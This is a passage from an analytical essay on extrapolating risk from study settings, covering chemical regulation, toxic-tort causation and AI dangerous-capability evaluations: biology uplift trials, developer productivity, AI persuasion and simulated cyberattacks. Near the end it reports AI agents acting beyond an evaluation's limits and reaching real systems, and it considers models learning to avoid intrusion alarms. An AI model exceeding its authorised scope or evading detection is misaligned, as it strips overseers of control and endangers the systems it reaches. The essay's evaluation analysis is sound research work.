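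Studying exposed people will not fill most of the gap. Regulators typically aim to keep risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, which is usually too low for epidemiologists to measure. To detect one extra case per 100,000 people where 1% get the disease anyway, researchers would need about 1.6 billion people in each group. Regulators therefore have to extrapolate the size of the effect from animals or from people exposed to much higher doses. If Steel is right that size is harder to extrapolate than direction, a regulator who insists on an estimate of size before acting is relying on the less reliable evidence, and a manufacturer will always be able to dispute one of the estimate's assumptions.

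The main argument against acting on direction alone is the toxicologists' maxim that "the dose makes the poison". Every chemical, even water, is hazardous at some dose, so a rule that restricted all hazards would restrict every chemical. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which hazards count, and it is hard to see how to do that sensibly without considering dose. Even some carcinogens may be harmless below a threshold, if they cause cancer only through a mechanism that needs a minimum dose to start.

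Hazard-based rules can also push firms towards substances that nobody has examined. A chemical that causes 20 cases a year may be listed as a hazard because scientists studied it thoroughly. If firms replace it with a chemical that causes 200 cases but is unlisted for lack of study, the rule has done harm that nobody will recognise for a while.

Regulators often compromise by estimating the risk under cautious assumptions. A standard for an inhaled carcinogen will usually assume that people breathe it 24 hours a day for 70 years, so the estimate is closer to an upper bound than to a best guess. If even this estimate is below the break-even point, restricting the substance isn't worth the cost. But if the estimate is above that point, the true risk could still be far below it, and the regulator would need a lower bound to be sure that a restriction was justified. Hazard-based rules seem most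 defensible when a tested and affordable substitute exists, because the size of the risk matters least then.

### Can it cause this, and did it here?

In American courts, someone who claims that a substance made them ill must establish both general causation, meaning that the substance can cause the disease, and specific causation, meaning that it caused their own disease. Eaton and colleagues describe hazard identification as roughly equivalent to general causation, and the dose-response relationship as fundamental to specific causation. A court could accept that processed meat causes colorectal cancer and still have no reason to think that it caused a particular man's tumour.

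Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, explain how size comes in. A claimant in a civil case has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. If exposure multiplies the risk by *R*, the proportion of cases among exposed people that would not have happened without the exposure is

$$\frac{R-1}{R}$$

This proportion is more than half only if *R* is greater than 2, so some courts look for a doubled risk. For someone who ate 50 grams of processed meat a day, *R* is 1.18 and the proportion is 15%. For a smoker with lung cancer, *R* is about 20 and the proportion is 95%.

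The calculation also extrapolates, from the people in a study to the claimant, and it can fail for the reasons already discussed. Green and colleagues point out that a risk measured in people who smoked half a pack a day for 20 years doesn't apply to someone who smoked two packs a day for 30. They also quote epidemiologists who note that a study's figure is an average, so a 1.5-fold risk might consist of a fivefold risk in 10% of people and a 1.1-fold risk in everyone else. The average figure gives a 33% probability that exposure caused a claimant's disease, but the probability is 80% for a claimant in the sensitive group and 9% for one outside it.

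The calculation also assumes that the substance protects nobody. Suppose 100 people in a group would fall ill without the exposure, and the exposure prevents 40 of those cases but causes 90 new ones. Then 150 people fall ill and *R* is 1.5. The formula attributes a third of the cases to the exposure, but the exposure caused 90 of the 150, or 60%. Opposing effects, which made direction hard to extrapolate, would also lead a court using this formula to underestimate how many people the substance has harmed.

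Other courts accept a smaller increase when there is evidence about the individual. Suppose genes account for half of the cases that occur without exposure, and doctors can show that a claimant's illness wasn't genetic. Any *R* above 1.5 is then enough, because at 1.5 the exposure causes as many cases as all other non-genetic causes combined. One federal court, quoted by Green and colleagues, refused to treat a relative risk of 2 as a "password" and weighed it alongside the rest of the evidence.

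A strict threshold has odd results. A company whose product multiplies the risk by 2.1 caused 52% of the cases among exposed people and may have to pay for all of them, but if the product multiplied the risk by 1.9, the company would have caused 47% and might pay for none. Judge Richard Posner and others proposed awarding damages in proportion to the probability of causation, but by 2011 the courts had not adopted this in cases about toxic substances. Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* found that the new edition of the judges' manual, published at the end of 2025, kept a lot of the old epidemiology chapter.

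The best-known ruling on animal evidence is the Supreme Court's 1997 decision in *General Electric v. Joiner*. Robert Joiner was an electrician who often had to put his hands and arms into transformer cooling fluid, some of which contained PCBs. He had smoked for about eight years. He developed small-cell lung cancer in 1991 and argued that the PCBs had promoted it.

Joiner's experts relied partly on experiments with mice. According to the Supreme Court's opinion (reproduced on FindLaw), researchers had injected massive, highly concentrated doses of PCBs into the stomachs or abdomens of infant mice, whereas Joiner was an adult exposed to far less. The mice had developed a different kind of tumour from his. No study had found that adult mice developed cancer after exposure to PCBs, and one of the experts admitted that no study had shown that PCBs caused cancer in any other species. The trial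 judge excluded the experts' testimony, and the Supreme Court held that she was entitled to do so.

The Court said the issue was whether these animal studies supported these opinions, and it did not reject animal evidence in general. It said Joiner had not explained how anyone could extrapolate from the studies to the opinions. Environmental Law Reporter's *General Elec. Co. v. Joiner* summarises the principle that a court may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. Justice Stevens noted in a separate opinion that the Court had not said a judge would be wrong to admit the testimony. He objected that the trial judge had examined the studies one at a time when the experts had relied on all of them together. Reiss would probably agree, since on his theory the whole body of evidence justifies a hypothesis.

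Congress had banned most production and sale of PCBs in 1978, 13 years before Joiner's diagnosis. The ban is compatible with the ruling because a legislature can act on evidence that PCBs probably harm some people, while a court has to decide whether they harmed one man in a particular way at the dose he received. Stevens mentioned that the Environmental Protection Agency also weighs all the evidence together, but uses a somewhat different threshold from a trial's.

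### Acting before the size is known

Regulators, like AI developers setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, often have to decide before anyone has measured the effect they are worried about. The precautionary argument is that waiting for the measurement can cost more than acting on the direction alone. Suppose the earlier chemical, which reaches a million people, has an effect of either 0.2 or 0.002 points, and a study to find out which would take ten years. If the effect is large, waiting wastes £180 million a year, or £1.8 billion by the time the results arrive. If it is small, acting at once wastes £18 million a year, or £180 million. Provided that the regulator can lift the restriction afterwards, acting at once wastes less on average if the chance of the large effect is more than 1 in 11.

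This is a good argument against demanding a precise size, but it relies on more than direction. The regulator needs a reason to think the chance of a large effect is at least 9%, and knowing that the effect is positive doesn't give her one. She might get one from data on similar chemicals or from the dose at which animals fell ill. Both are evidence about size, so Weinberger's objection applies to the decision as well as the inference.

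The argument also gets much weaker when the measure does harm of its own. Suppose that manufacturers would switch to another chemical that causes 100 cases a year of an equally serious disease. On balance, the ban then prevents 1,900 cases a year if the first chemical's effect is large, and adds 80 if it is small. The regulator knows the direction of both chemicals' effects but still doesn't know whether the ban will make people healthier. Like the contraceptive pill, the ban affects health through two opposing paths. Appealing to precaution doesn't help, because it counts against the replacement as much as against the original.

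Justice Breyer had a similar worry in *Joiner*. He wrote that good health and economic well-being depend on manufactured substances, and that judges should screen scientific evidence carefully so that the threat of liability "does not destroy the wrong ones".

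## Harmful AI capabilities tested in one setting and met in another

Before releasing a new AI model, developers usually test whether it could help people do serious harm. They can't measure that harm directly by letting criminals use the model, so they or outside testers judge what it might do in the world from the results of written exercises, laboratory tasks, conversations with paid volunteers or attacks on simulated computer networks. If nobody outside the company has the model yet, this is what Khosrowi calls predictive extrapolation.

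Many of these tests measure uplift, which is how much better people with access to an AI system do at a task than people without it. Uplift can be negative if the AI misleads people or wastes their time.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run trials in which participants spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer critical mistakes.

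These participants only had to write, whereas somebody in the target setting would also have to obtain materials, do the work and notice when it was going wrong. According to the system card for the Claude 4 models (the developer's report on how it tested them), quoted by the technology news site The Stack, expert testers noted "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process, but the models also made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors". Both findings can be true, because help with some steps doesn't raise overall success if another step still stops everyone.

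Larger studies have found big effects on other work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) across eight sets of biology problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI says some AI-written protocols have since proved feasible in a laboratory, though this does not show that a novice could carry them out.

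*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through five tasks that resemble stages in producing a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The researchers assessing the work did not know which group each person was in.

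The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks.

| What they estimated | Success with AI ÷ success without | 95% interval | Probability that AI helps |
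|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, from the raw counts | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | – |
| Core sequence, from the pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | 78% |
| A typical task, from the pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 86% |

None of these results establishes the direction of AI's effect. The raw counts would have favoured AI if two more people in the AI group had finished. Under the pooled model, AI probably helps on a typical task, but there is roughly a one in seven chance that it has no effect or makes performance worse.

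The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of AI at the success rates Hong and colleagues found. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the sequence. If AI raises a 6.6% success rate by a factor of 1.4, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people went from one step to the next, and a group that starts well tends to stay ahead. AI also seemed to help with one of the easier tasks, which 69% of people with AI and 55% of people without it completed. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, calls the overall pattern "directional signs" of a modest benefit,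 which seems about right.

The size of the effect probably changed between the computer and the laboratory, but these two studies don't show how much of the change came from moving into a laboratory. The highest plausible value for a typical laboratory task is 2.62, just below Zhang's lowest, 2.63. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. But the two studies are not harmonized in Slough and Tyson's sense, because they used different tasks and measures of success. The ratios also have different ceilings, since AI can't multiply the success rate by more than 1.8 where 55% of people succeed without it.

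AI can save novices time with good advice or send them in the wrong direction with bad advice, and they often can't tell which they have. Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently gave wrong answers in one of the tasks. Participants with AI also searched the internet less than the others, so they may have missed better advice. Steel's condition of consonance would fail for anyone whom AI misled more than it helped, and whether that happens depends on how accurate the model is.

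Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They attribute some of the failures to mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so they think a new trial could find more uplift. That is plausible, but it is another extrapolation, because they have shown that newer models give better advice on some questions, not that novices using those models get further in the laboratory.

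A related dispute is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. If novices fail mainly because they lack it, better advice won't help them much. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is a weak barrier and that biosecurity professionals risk relying on it too much.

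Even a clear result from Hong and colleagues' laboratory would need a second extrapolation, to people who intend harm. The trial supplied a working laboratory and separated the tasks, which made the work easier than it would be for those people. But they might also have more training, more time or a better model than the participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with university-level biology may benefit more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

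### Developers who got slower

Software is a useful comparison because researchers can study real work without endangering anyone. Earlier studies had mostly found that AI tools make programmers more productive, but many used artificial tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by the research non-profit METR, used tasks that experienced developers already had to do on their own projects. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

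Extrapolating from the artificial tasks to these developers would have given the wrong direction for the effect. The two cases differed in more than setting, though, since the developers were unusually skilled and knew their projects well.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. Both intervals include zero (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%).

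METR has fairly good evidence that AI slowed developers in early 2025, but much weaker evidence that it later sped up those who returned. The estimates went from 19% slower to 18% faster, but that change falls short of a reversal under Gail and Simon's test. On a logarithmic scale, which treats slowdowns and speedups symmetrically, the first estimate is about 2.2 standard errors above zero and the second about 1.4 below. When these two numbers are squared, the smaller result is 1.9, and the test requires 2.71 to show a reversal. The test also treats the two groups as independent, which isn't quite true here because some developers were in both.

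METR thinks the later figures understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. TFD's reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speed-up of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If those are the tasks people withheld, the measured average is too low.

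Asking people directly doesn't settle the question. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. The first figure refers to the period when METR's trial found that AI made developers slower. Both results could be right, because the survey covered different people and asked about value, not time. But METR has tentative reasons to think the survey answers are too high, and its own staff, who knew how wrong such impressions can be, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

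If better tools can change the direction of an estimate within a year, the biology trial's result from mid-2025 is poor evidence about the models people use now, even in an identical laboratory.

### Persuasion that fades

Effects on opinion give a clearer example of direction holding while size changes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

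The human persuaders were canvassers from a British fundraising firm and 56 debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
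|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI had an advantage on all ten policy issues, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points. By Egami and Hartman's reasoning, this is good evidence that AI would also have an advantage on an eleventh issue of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence about conversations by telephone or between friends, because every conversation in the study was a text exchange between strangers.

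In one experiment, AI normally wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), though it still changed people's minds. So on a platform that limits messages to a sentence or two, AI may well still persuade people, but it may not do so better than experts.

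Participants lose nothing by changing a rating, and they may give the answer they think the researchers want. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a final experiment with money. After talking to an AI or a canvasser, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1).

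The donation experiment adds new evidence because earlier research had found that AI's effects on attitudes and on actions could be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information did less to produce political action. It shows that AI can beat professionals at changing what people do, at least when the action is small and cheap. It doesn't show that the same conversation changes both opinions and behaviour, because the AI had different instructions in this experiment, which were to explain what a donation would achieve.

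The amounts also differ greatly from those in ordinary fundraising. The canvassers' firm had previously raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. People may give away a bonus they have just received more readily than their own savings. The experiment gives no reason to expect AI to triple donations of £36, let alone votes for a candidate.

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3) after five to ten months. Human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. AI's effect had therefore shrunk by 85% but was still positive and still larger than that of humans. This is the pattern Steel describes, except that the target is a later date instead of a different population.

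When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the conversation, however, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated. A political campaign that wants votes months later would have more reason to worry about this result than one that can talk to people the day before an election.

Predicting the harm from persuasive AI also requires knowing what the AI would replace. A campaign that uses AI instead of human canvassers gains the difference between their effects, while one that uses AI to reach people nobody would otherwise have contacted gains AI's full effect. The trial measured both quantities for its own participants, but its results don't show which one applies in an election.

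### Simulated networks and defended ones

AISI tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks on their own against simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. Testers direct the model to attack and give it initial access to the network. The biology trials, by contrast, compare people who have AI with people who don't. A success on a cyber range therefore identifies a hazard, but the risk also depends on who uses the model and which networks they attack.

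AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated attack in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

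With so few attempts, the percentages are rough. Three successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But no model had completed either range before, so capability clearly increased.

The study setting is a small, undefended network. AISI points out that its ranges lack active defenders and the software real organisations use to detect intruders, and that models are not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In July 2026 AISI still listed the same gaps. The British science ministry and National Cyber Security Centre, in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), likewise caution that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding.

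Suppose a model completes all 32 steps of an attack in 60% of attempts when nobody is watching. Defenders might lower that rate, because each step has some chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack.

| Chance of detection at each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 2% |

The model still raises an otherwise helpless attacker's chance of success in every row, but the effect in the last row is only about a thirtieth of that in the first. Even a 2% chance could matter to someone who can attack thousands of networks at little cost. The table also assumes that the model can't learn to avoid alarms, which it had no reason to do in AISI's tests.

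Even the direction of the effect is uncertain if the question is whether AI will increase the total number of successful attacks. AISI reports that defenders are using recent models to find weaknesses in their own systems, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) notes that attackers and defenders both use the same improvements in AI. Like the contraceptive pill, a better model therefore has opposing effects, and a range without defenders captures only the one that helps attackers. The overall effect depends on how quickly each side adopts the model.

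Later in 2026, AI agents reached real systems during cyber tests. AISI, which had seen agents act beyond the limits of one of its own evaluations, called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". Some of the evidence now comes from the target, so concluding that AI agents can affect real systems no longer requires extrapolating from a simulation. In Reiss's terms, the incidents are direct support for that hypothesis. In Steel's terms, they show that at least one path to the outcome was open in some real systems.

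The incidents give much less information about how often an attack would succeed. One success could come from two attempts or from two thousand, and failures are easier to miss than successes. The systems that agents reached may also have been easier targets than most. The incidents also do not measure uplift, because an agent that goes beyond its instructions is a different cause from a criminal who directs an agent. Even so, a developer who had dismissed the simulations as unrealistic would now have to explain why the remaining differences still offer protection.

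### What "significant uplift" claims

Many AI developers set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. They often describe these levels as "significant", "substantial" or "material" uplift, so whether a model reaches one depends on the size of its effect. A model that made a novice very slightly more likely to succeed would have positive uplift, but so does a good textbook, and it would be unreasonable to treat every textbook as a weapon.

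"Significant" can also mislead because it can mean either "important" or "unlikely to be due to chance alone". Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in their main outcome, but a trial that small could easily have missed an important effect.

How much evidence a developer needs depends on whether it has to show that a model crosses the threshold or that it doesn't. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) took the second approach with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could not rule out that the model crossed the relevant threshold, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards. Ruling out a large effect requires an upper bound on its size. Here is what the pooled estimate for a typical task in Hong and colleagues' trial, with its interval of 0.74 to 2.62, would show under three possible definitions of "significant":

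| "Significant" means that AI multiplies success by at least | Does the trial show that AI does this? | Does it rule this out? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | No | No |
| 2 | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes |

Under either of the first two definitions, a developer that must rule out significant uplift would add safeguards after reading this trial, but a developer that adds them only once significant uplift is demonstrated would not. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much uplift is meaningful. The trial rules out the tripling in the bottom row only for the novices, tasks and models it tested.

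Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) shows how a claim about effect size can become part of a release decision. Reflection, an AI developer, wanted to know whether its new model, Beam, would help novices more than Kimi K3, another company's model. Participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using only the model assigned to them, and graders checked each plan against 14 criteria. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Because the sample was small and included a significant outlier, Reflection wrote that "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift".

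A small sample with an outlier makes the estimate uncertain in both directions, so it can't establish that an effect is too small to matter. Comparing two models shows only which one helps more, and both could help a great deal compared with the internet alone. Very low scores in both groups would be better evidence for Reflection's conclusion, provided that people who write poor plans also fail in the laboratory. Comparing the two models is better suited to estimating how much danger Beam's release would add to what Kimi K3 already makes possible.

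The effect size that matters for a threshold is how much harm to expect, and even an exact measurement of uplift would not give it. Suppose that 20 people a year try to make a weapon and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. One of them will succeed about every 50 years. If AI multiplies each person's chance by 1.4, the interval falls to about 36 years. If AI also makes the attempt seem worthwhile to twice as many people, the interval falls to about 18 years. An uplift trial would measure 1.4 in both cases, because researchers ask every participant to try.
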